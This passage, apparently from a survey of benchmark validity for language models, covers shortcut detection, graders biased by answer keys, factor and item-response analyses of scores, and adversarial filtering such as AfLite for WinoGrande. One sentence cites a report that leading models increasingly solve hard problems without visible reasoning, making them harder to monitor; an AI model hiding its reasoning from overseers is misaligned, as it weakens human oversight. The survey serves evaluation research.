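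More test grids per puzzle also help. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A rule that works by coincidence should fail on some of the ten grids, but a model that knows the right rule would also fail on some if it made occasional copying mistakes.

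### Derivations and shortcuts in hard science

For difficult science problems, the concern is that a model finds the answer by search, guesswork or memory when the problem calls for a derivation. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, used a panel of three language models to look for this in 3,528 solutions to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Let *C* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if not, and let *H* be 1 if the panel flags a shortcut at an essential step. Derivation-adjusted accuracy is the average of

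*C* × (1 − *H*),

so it gives credit only for right answers without a flagged shortcut. These are the results for five of the 11 models:

| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 44.1% |

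The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third. Gemini's low rate is not quite comparable with the others, because Gemini was on the judging panel and no model judged its own solutions. A flag normally needed two votes out of three, but a flag on a Gemini solution needed both of the other judges to agree.

Subject experts labelled 300 of the solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. With those error rates, this holds only if the true rate is above about 30%, because below that false alarms outnumber misses. However, false alarms seem to be rarer on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions.

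What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. The solution is good evidence that the model can solve the problem, even though it reveals little about the model's skill in number theory.

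Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for false steps instead of shortcuts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

About 16% of the right answers came with a false step, but the argument for the answer depended on that step in only two of the 24 cases. In the others, the model repaired or abandoned the faulty step, made a false side remark, or made a calculation error too small to matter. In one of the two serious cases, the model had to count how many values in a series lie below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them are equal, but both are below 14 (about 11.79 and 11.85), so the count was still right.

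Counting responses with flawed reasoning can therefore greatly overstate how many points were undeserved. The same caution applies to *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied texts, where 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Some of these responses corrected the problem along the way.

### Graders who know the answer

Reading hundreds of solutions takes experts a long time, so evaluators often use language models as graders. These tend to approve bad reasoning if it ends in the right answer. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took maths problems with correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning but kept the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or substituted a circular argument. Nine reasoning models could solve at least 94.7% of the original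 problems, but GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of the spoiled solutions as flawed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%, and people recognised 74.5% of an easier selection. The models often solved the problem themselves and checked whether the answers matched. The results may partly depend on how strict the graders were, since people were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step.

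Yeadon and colleagues directly tested how being given an answer affects models' judgment of a solution. They gave seven models solutions with a wrong final answer and told them that this answer was known to be correct. The models flagged 66 percentage points fewer solutions as flawed than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had none. When the researchers instead paired sound solutions with a false answer key, flags rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the new flags the models placed the supposed error in an intermediate step.

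Graders should therefore work without the answer key, but the task is then hard. Eight models working without the key averaged 64% on a score that gives equal weight to recognising flawed and sound solutions; guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 84%.

Answer keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found a faulty reference answer in 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore separates a model's own errors from benchmark errors and from grader errors, such as when a scoring program rejects a correct formula because it is written in an unexpected form. Only the model's own errors are evidence that it lacks the ability.

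### Written reasoning and computation

Even a perfect grader can assess only what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of cases. This makes the rules more credible, but a model could also find the grid another way and then write a rule that fits it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

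Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for an intermediate fact that the model never writes down. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) does this with puzzles made of city pairs. After examples such as "Lausanne, Bern", the model has to complete "Oshawa" with Ottawa, the capital of the same country. The prompt never mentions Canada, so the model would need to represent the country internally if it joined two facts, but not if it had memorised the pair Oshawa and Ottawa. The researchers found evidence that the model first identifies the country and then the capital, and that a small number of attention heads identify the country.

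A model may not always recall the two facts in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that recalling either fact makes the other easier to recall. So if researchers didn't find the country before the capital, that would be weak evidence that the model had memorised the pair.

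## Comparing score patterns across models and questions

Ordinary scores are easier to collect than grades of a model's reasoning or evidence from its internals. With scores for many models on many tests, an evaluator can check which tests rank the models similarly and whether a common ability would explain the pattern.

### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

Models that do well on one test of an ability should also do well on other tests of it (convergent validity), and scores should correlate less between tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns gives the example of two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores predict the results of a geography quiz just as well, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

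The basic factor model expresses this as an equation:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of a model's test scores, and *f* is the list of its abilities, called factors. *L* contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each ability, and *e* is the error specific to each test, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. With one test and one ability, the score is the loading times the ability, plus error. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher estimates all the loadings from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests measure which ability, then checks whether the scores fit that structure.

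Suppose that algebra and geometry tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on mathematical ability, and questions about stories and news have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on reading ability. If all scores and abilities have a variance of 1, two tests of the same ability correlate at the product of their loadings. For tests of different abilities, we also multiply by the correlation between the abilities, here 0.5:

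| Pair of tests | Two abilities | One general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra and geometry | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Stories and news | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Algebra and stories | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Algebra and news | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Geometry and stories | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Geometry and news | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The first two rows are the same in both columns, so agreement between the two maths tests can't show that mathematics is a separate ability, but the other four rows can.

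In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that language models' scores on different tests correlate at 0.73 on average. They put the average for human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They had chosen 12 tests to represent four human abilities, including fluid reasoning and domain-specific knowledge, but Kearns reports that the scores of 591 models did not fit that division. A statistical model with one general factor and one factor for reading, writing and knowledge did fit, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues likewise found that a few factors capture most of the structure in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks.

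### Ability or model size

Kearns suspects that such general factors are stand-ins for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, which makes tests correlate even if they have little else in common. In a factor model that omits size, this shared variation will show up as an ability. Human test-takers have no comparable design parameter that predicts their scores.

To test this, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models, with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes following shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. An ordinary five-factor model assigned 72% of the tasks' shared variance to a single factor, and parameter count explained 47% of that factor's variation.

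The alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two parts:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *u* and *x*′ = *Lf* + *e*.

The first part predicts abilities from the number of parameters, *n*, as scaling laws do, and includes a term, *u*, for differences between models of equal size. The second part is the factor model with its error term. An earlier method by Ruan and colleagues used principal components, which have no error term, so a quirk in one task's format can count as ability.

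The scores are on a new scale, up to a constant shift and stretch for each task:

*x*′ = log((*x* − *c*)/(1 − *x*)),

where *c* is chance level. This allows for guessing and stretches the top of the range. With four options, a rise from 90% to 98% counts about three times as much as a rise from 40% to 48%.

The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first had its highest loadings on tasks such as counting objects, and the second on tasks such as judging causes and detecting sarcasm. The third had its highest loadings on tasks that require keeping track of changes over several steps, and appeared mostly in the largest models. It comes closest of the three to deep reasoning, although the names and descriptions of exploratory factors are always the researcher's interpretation.

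The change of score scale, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns concludes that including size reveals the factor to be illusory, but in one of the thesis's own comparisons, a statistical model with the new scale and no information about size divided the variance almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size did improve two statistics that weigh fit against complexity, but measures of fit alone became slightly worse.

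Parameter count leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained, so calling the factor a "stand-in for size" is also too strong. After Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from the scores, the tasks still correlated at 0.48 on average. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect the amount of training data, which parameter count doesn't measure, but a real general ability would produce the same pattern.

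Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. Kearns left out one task at a time, fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of that task's scores, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 with the structured model, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and a single task, on temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of it.

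Leaderboards contain many close relatives of the same model, so the number of models overstates how much independent evidence they provide. Ilić and Gignac kept 591 of 3,862 models, partly to avoid this redundancy. Kearns removed only models with missing results.

### Questions that reward two abilities

Factor models usually start from total scores, but a benchmark's questions may not all reward the same ability. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, models the answer to each question. In its multidimensional form, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives it, the probability of a right answer is

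*P* = σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *d*),

here written for two abilities. *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how well the question distinguishes models that are strong or weak in each, and *d* reflects how easy the question is. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose a question in a safety benchmark has *a* = 0.4 for safety, *a* = 1.5 for reasoning and *d* = 0. A model with a safety level of 1 and a reasoning level of 0 has a 60% chance of answering it correctly. A less safe model, with a safety level of 0 and a reasoning level of 1, has a higher chance of 82%.

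Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute released in September 2026, applies this method to the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, but the method received no information about which was which. It found two main dimensions, which match safety and general reasoning, and found them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. Most benchmarks lined up with their intended purpose, but some were mixed:

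| Questions | Intended to test | Main association |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | General reasoning |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge, where not providing it is the desired result | General reasoning, with better reasoners scoring lower |
| HarmBench, standard and contextual | Refusal of harmful requests | Safety |
| HarmBench, copyright | Refusal to reproduce protected text | Much weaker link to safety |
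| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | Refusal of disguised harmful requests | Safety |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts | Willingness to help with harmless requests | General reasoning |

One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. It is meant to reveal age prejudice, but a model also has to keep track of who did what. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading or reasoning, a problem Messick calls irrelevant difficulty.

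The label "general reasoning", like any benchmark's name, may be inaccurate. The dimension represents whatever helps models do well on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, which could include factual knowledge, model size or skill with answer options. BenchMIRT can show that BBQ belongs with these benchmarks without showing that any of them measures reasoning.

Questions on one subject may also fail to form a single scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among six MMLU subjects, a statistical model with one ability parameter fitted high school psychology best and abstract algebra worst. An evaluator should check whether the algebra questions form a single scale before reporting one ability score for them.

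### What people and models find hard

Many benchmarks reuse exams written for people. The test-makers have checked that the questions work together as a test, but *Position* (2025) gives two reasons why those checks may not carry over to language models. The models don't belong to the population the test-makers studied, so a question's difficulty and loading may be different for them. The construct may also differ, because human abilities develop through having a body and a social life.

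Studies of questionnaires support this concern. *Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026) compared people's and models' answers to workplace surveys. On average, models failed to distinguish 68% of the subscale pairs tested, compared with 33% for people. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared the structure of people's and models' answers to two personality questionnaires and concluded that the traits may not exist in language models. But questionnaires collect self-descriptions, so these results apply only indirectly to tests with right answers.

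García-Hidalgo provides more direct evidence from the Spanish specialty exams described earlier. For each of 828 questions, the study compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of 12 model configurations that did. The correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval, 0.34 to 0.45).

A correlation near 1 was not possible, because 80.7% of the questions were answered correctly by all 12 configurations, which leaves little variation. García-Hidalgo simulated what would happen if people and models found the same questions hard and models were simply better by a fixed amount. The simulated correlation was 0.63, clearly above the observed 0.40. So models differ from people in which questions they find hard as well as in overall ability, although part of the difference may come from questions with images. The 12 configurations used models from only two companies and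 were each run once, so the result may not apply to other models.

The mismatch was greater on a school chemistry test. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues gave the test's 22 questions to 931 students and six chatbots, with 20 attempts per chatbot (*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*). The average scores were similar, at 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, but the two groups' success rates on individual questions had almost no correlation (about −0.07). On one question, 48% of the students' answers and 98% of the chatbots' answers were right, while on another, 66% of the students' answers and 24% of the chatbots' were right.

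An item shows differential functioning if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. One of the paper's two methods uses the equation

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*R* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*RG*,

where *R* is the number of other questions a test-taker got right, and *G* is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. A *β*₂ other than zero means that the question favours one group. A *β*₃ other than zero means that the advantage depends on ability. This method flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions. As a control, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times and recorded how often the method flagged questions by mistake.

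The method gives an evaluator a useful list of questions to inspect, but it doesn't show why they were flagged. A question may favour chatbots because it contains a clue, or because it asks for a fact that students forget and models have read many times. Some questions included figures, so chatbots may also have had trouble reading the page. Also, 20 attempts by one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students' answers.

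These results also mean that how hard a question is for people is a poor guide to the depth of reasoning it requires. A question that most students fail may require many dependent steps, or it may require one obscure fact that a model can recall immediately.

### Shortcuts shared by all the tests

Correlated scores show that tests have something in common. If all of them contain the same kind of clue, that may be what they have in common. Suppose that two tests depend equally on reasoning and on skill at spotting clues in the options, and that these two skills are unrelated across models. The correlation between the tests is the square of the loading on reasoning plus the square of the loading on clues:

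| Loading on reasoning | Loading on clues | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Any number of additional tests with the same clues would also fit in perfectly. Testing more models would make the 0.72 more precise but wouldn't show which row is right.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and found three factors, which it calls quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. The questions most typical of these factors come from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, respectively. Each factor may therefore reflect either an ability or the habits of one benchmark's makers. For example, HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written, so "procedural commonsense" could partly be skill at telling human writing from machine writing.

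Kearns's 19 tasks are also all multiple-choice and scored by letter, so a small model that can't connect letters with options will do badly on all of them. Kearns acknowledges that this shared format limits what the results can show about other kinds of benchmark.

An evaluator can look for the effect of question format by testing each ability in two formats. If models' scores on multiple-choice maths correlate more strongly with their scores on multiple-choice history than with their scores on free-text maths, the format is contributing a lot to the scores. The comparison can't detect a shortcut that works in both formats. For example, a model that has memorised the answers may score well with or without options.

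### Rankings and scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine. He has studied where they went wrong and why they drove progress anyway. They may have done so because a benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores are too high.

Suppose model A solves 70% of a benchmark's four-option questions by reasoning and model B solves 60%. If both guess on the rest, they score 77.5% and 70%. If both also use a clue that gives away the answers to half of the questions they can't solve, they score about 89% and 85%. Both scores are misleading, but A is still ahead. If only B uses the clue, B leads 85% to 77.5%. A shortcut that all models use equally can therefore leave the ranking unchanged, but one that some models use much more than others can reverse it.

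In the results described earlier, removing questions with suspected shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged, but denying credit for flagged solutions changed the order, as did removing the answer options. Rankings seem to be more reliable than scores, but an evaluator has to test this for each benchmark and group of models.

Researchers sometimes check a benchmark by comparing its ranking of models with the rankings on other leaderboards, which *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) calls benchmark agreement testing. Agreement makes it less likely that a ranking is an accident of one set of questions, but it can't rule out a shortcut that works on all the leaderboards.

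Noise can also change a ranking. It is often unclear whether differences in rank reflect capability or the evaluation itself, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses factor analysis on more than 4,000 models to separate the sources of these differences. In the Spanish exams, the top score has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points and the strongest configurations scored similarly, so their exact order means little. Even a correct ranking shows only which model is better at the test, not whether the best one answers by reasoning.

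### Three theories of validity

What would it take, then, to show that a score measures reasoning? Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three answers:

| Theory | A test score is a valid measure of reasoning if ... | Main difficulty with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | It relates to other measurements as a theory of reasoning predicts | Researchers need such a theory first |
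| Messick and Kane | Evidence supports the conclusions people draw from it | The theory gives little help in defining reasoning |
| Borsboom | Reasoning exists in the model, and differences in it cause differences in scores | Researchers would have to find reasoning inside the model |

Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's theory. Borsboom's theory requires strong evidence that an ability exists inside a model, and research on models' internals has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition or recognising a particular place. Messick and Kane avoid this requirement by asking whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation. But their theory also covers the consequences of using a test, and it doesn't explain what a disputed term such as "reasoning" means.

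For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations among constructs and measurements. A network for reasoning might predict that models good at syllogisms are also good at planning, and that both abilities are related to working memory. Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network before writing any questions, so that a benchmark doesn't leave out an important part of the construct.

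In the best reply, Borsboom objects that relations can give a term a meaning without showing that it refers to anything real. He also doubts that psychology's networks are detailed enough to single out one construct. Freiesleben answers that the lack of detail may be a practical problem, since people have limited time for tests. A language model can take hundreds of tests, so researchers can build a much more detailed network.

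More tests help only if the network makes the right predictions. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, the source of Ilić and Gignac's four abilities. The model scores in their study did not fit that division, which could mean that the tests were poor measures or that models' abilities have a different structure. Freiesleben accepts that the second is possible but argues that a human theory at least keeps "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning.

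Borsboom's objection is strongest for shortcuts. If a network consists only of correlations, a clue shared by all the reasoning tests can produce the predicted pattern. But Cronbach and Meehl's networks can also include experiments, as in their example of threatening the students' money to see whether ambition explains the scores. A network for reasoning should therefore also predict that rewording a clue leaves a model's score unchanged and that adding a dependent step makes a question harder. Researchers can test both predictions without settling whether reasoning exists as a separate thing inside the model.

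## Writing questions that resist shortcuts

Most of the checks so far apply to existing questions. When writing new questions, you can design them so that the intended reasoning and the likely shortcuts lead to different answers. If both lead to the same answer, you can't tell from a model's answer which one it used, however hard the question is.

Suppose a test asks who has more pencils, Anna or Ben. The intended method is to multiply the number of boxes by the pencils in each. A model might instead pick the person with more boxes, or the person with fuller boxes:

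| Anna | Ben | Multiply | More boxes | Fuller boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 boxes of 6 | 3 boxes of 4 | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| 2 boxes of 3 | 4 boxes of 5 | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| 5 boxes of 2 | 3 boxes of 6 | Ben | Anna | Ben |
| 6 boxes of 4 | 2 boxes of 7 | Anna | Anna | Ben |

All three strategies score 100% on the first two items. On the last two, multiplying still scores 100% and each shortcut scores 50%.

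Adding the two numbers still gives the right answer in every row. A question comparing nine boxes of 1 with three boxes of 4 would expose that shortcut, but a writer can only rule out the shortcuts they think of.

### Auditing a test before any model takes it

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turn this principle into a formal audit. They write out a list of strategies as small programs and check whether a good strategy and a bad one would ever respond differently on the test. Let *τ* be 1 for a strategy with the property the test is meant to detect, and 0 for the others. A set of observations *O* identifies *τ* if and only if, for every two strategies *h* and *h*′,

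*τ*(*h*) ≠ *τ*(*h*′) implies that *h* and *h*′ respond differently somewhere in *O*.

If a test fails this condition, collecting more data of the same kind can't repair it.

The items are small logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. In an invented example, clerks with a badge may enter the archive, Mara is a clerk and Mara has a badge, so "Mara may enter the archive" is true. Each problem also has two edited versions. Here, replacing the fact about the badge changes the answer to unknown, while adding a fact about the archive's windows leaves it true.

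The audit covers seven strategies, including an ideal one, one that keeps its old answer after every edit and one that changes its answer after any edit. All seven respond identically to the original problems. The full design distinguishes all seven using 36 observations per problem (three versions, six ways of assigning letters to the answers and two ways of reading a model's choice). A search showed that two well-chosen observations, one from each kind of edit, are enough to tell the ideal strategy from the rest.

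Luo and colleagues then tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models got 62.0% of the original problems right, but they also gave the new answer after the edit that changed it and kept the old answer after the edit that didn't only 32.4% of the time. That gap is less dramatic than it looks, because a model that is right 62% of the time would get two versions right only 38% of the time if its errors were independent.

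Their pilot with 24 problems is better evidence. The models answered the original correctly in 232 trials, and in 164 of these they kept that answer after an edit had changed the correct answer to "unknown". However, they had no room to write out their reasoning, and the two kinds of edit differ in length and form.

### How adversarial filtering works

An evaluator who has no list of likely shortcuts can use simple models to find questions whose answers are suspiciously easy to predict. The best-known example is WinoGrande, which builds on the older Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences, called twins, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase.

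Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, paid crowdworkers to write 77,000 such questions. Three other workers checked each one, and 53,000 passed. To pass, a question needed a clear answer that most of the checkers chose, and the words near the pronoun could not give it away. The researchers then applied an algorithm called AfLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the questions and discard those. Use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
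2. Pick 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and test it on the rest. Do this 64 times.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, counting only scores of at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when fewer than 500 questions qualify or fewer than 10,000 remain.

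In the first round, a typical question is in the test portion about 50 times out of 64. If the classifiers get it right 45 of those times, its score is 0.9 and it is a candidate for removal. The process takes multiple rounds because each removal changes which of the remaining questions are predictable.

The final set had 12,282 questions. AfLite flagged one pair about a monkey who loved playing with balls and ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. The pleasant word goes with the toy he liked. No single word gives the answer away, so word counts like those of Gardner and colleagues would not reveal the pattern. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. Models that saw only the words around the blank scored close to chance.

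*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested the AfLite filter on artificial data with a known rule. The points formed rings that no straight line can separate, but 75% of them also carried a planted clue that let a linear classifier succeed. After filtering, far fewer points with the clue remained, and the linear classifier failed while a more flexible one still succeeded.

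Filtering SNLI also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92% to 62%. The drop alone doesn't show that the filter removed shortcuts, but a test on HANS supports that conclusion. On one group of HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, a model trained on the filtered data scored 46%, compared with 28% after training on all of SNLI and 20% after training on a random subset the same size as the filtered data.

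### What a filter keeps by mistake

A filter can't tell why models fail on an item. The item may require real reasoning, or its answer key may be wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the second possibility with ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled. If *π* is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of items that survive the filter and *c* the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

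*θ* = *πc*/*f*.

Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Only 3.8% of the images were misclassified by all 66 classifiers in the main experiment, and 61% of those were wrongly labelled. By the formula, the filter let through about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but less than 2% of the others.

It can help to have people check the questions left after filtering. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong and that people then judged to be clear. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ordinary ImageNet.

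Humanity's Last Exam, which also accepted only questions that the models of its day got wrong, has many faulty items. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of its 2,500 questions without changes, repaired 1,143 and labelled the other 689 uncertain. The filter may not be the main cause of these faults, since expert questions are hard to check in any case. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version, but reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence, which could explain some of the gain.

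The choice of filter model matters too. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a version of AfLite with 18 models on four datasets. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. All but the weakest models fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested. The rest of the ranking also varied by filter, partly because the scores were so close that a few items decided the order. Stronger filters also kept more of the items on which human annotators disagreed.

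*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) filters questions with five open-weight models and evaluates proprietary ones, to avoid handicapping the models it tests. The two groups may still share some weaknesses.

Strict filters also leave a small and unusual sample. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, started with 68,214 human-verified questions and kept 3,466, or 5%, after removing duplicates and every question that any of four models could answer. A model's score on the remaining questions is a poor estimate of its score on the original exams.

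### Later tests of Winograd questions

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for remaining clues with two partial-input tests. One deleted both candidates (the trophy and the suitcase) from the sentence, and the other kept only the part with the pronoun. RoBERTa still got 61% and 65% of the original Winograd schemas right, where chance is 50%. On WinoGrande it got 53% in both tests, so by this measure the filtering worked well.

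In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions so that the blank came last, discarding 82 faulty ones. All ten models in their main comparison did worse on the new wording, with Llama 2 70B falling from 78% to 70%. Memorisation seems to explain little of the drop, because only 22 of the questions appeared in the training data of an earlier Llama model.

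But the scoring changed along with the wording. Gevers and colleagues scored the original questions by comparing how probable the rest of the sentence was after each option. They scored the new ones by comparing the probabilities of the options themselves, which also depend on how common each option is. The drop could therefore come from lost clues, the new scoring method, or both.

### Credit only for both twins

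Twins make a stricter score possible. Elazar and colleagues give a point only if a model gets both sentences right, which is the earlier consistency score applied to pairs. With two options per sentence, random guessing falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A model that ignores the changed word does even worse, because it never gets both right:

| | Sentences scored singly | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
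| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Same option for both twins | 50% | 0% |
| RoBERTa on the original Winograd schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| RoBERTa on WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |

The two figures in the third row are consistent only if RoBERTa got one sentence right in nearly every pair it failed, so in those pairs changing the word did not change its choice. The drop on WinoGrande is larger but less informative, because a model that solved 43% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 71.5% on single sentences and 57% on pairs, close to the actual result.

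Paired scoring can't detect a shortcut that works on both twins. Sakaguchi and colleagues give an example of a bad pair, in which lions ate zebras because "they" are predators in one twin and because "they" are meaty in the other. A model can answer both correctly by word association alone.

Filtering can also interfere with paired scoring, because AfLite judges each sentence separately and often removes only one of a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of WinoGrande questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. A benchmark maker who wants both safeguards should keep or remove each pair as a whole.

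### Questions with known evidence

For most questions written by people, nobody knows exactly which information the answer requires. A program that generates the questions can record this. In the archive problem, the answer follows from one rule and two facts. The program can delete any of the three, which makes the answer "unknown", or add a rule to make the problem one step deeper. Luo and colleagues had a separate logic solver determine every answer before giving the problems to any model, and two people independently labelled 96 edited items and agreed on all of them.

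A set of tidy rules is less realistic because it has none of the vague statements, exceptions and facts that writers take for granted in real documents. Luo and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to natural text.

Generated questions can also contain shortcuts, as the random graphs of Abbe and colleagues did. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found several in benchmarks that use templates to ask about pictures and videos. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether books or something else is closer to the camera, and the books are closer in 60 of them. Each answer is correct, and the program that generates the questions has a record of what the picture shows, but a model can often answer correctly without using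 the picture.

### Screening before release

Brown and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers look for such patterns by training a model on the test itself. They split the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that never trained on it. The whole procedure took 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on a single chip. These are the average probabilities that Qwen2 7B gave to the correct option without seeing any images:

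| Benchmark | Without training | After training on the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (multiple choice) | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

A model can learn more shortcuts from VSI-Bench than from MMStar, whose makers selected questions that need the image, but the difference shows only after training. A model can learn little from the patterns in MMMU, a set of college-level questions, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge. A benchmark maker therefore needs to test models without the visual input both before and after training.

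The researchers then prepared a revised version, VSI-Bench-Debiased. Hand-written filters for each question type removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, mostly those with a typical answer, such as an object of average size for its kind. They compared the two versions using a video model fine-tuned on questions from the same templates:

| | With video | Without video | Difference |
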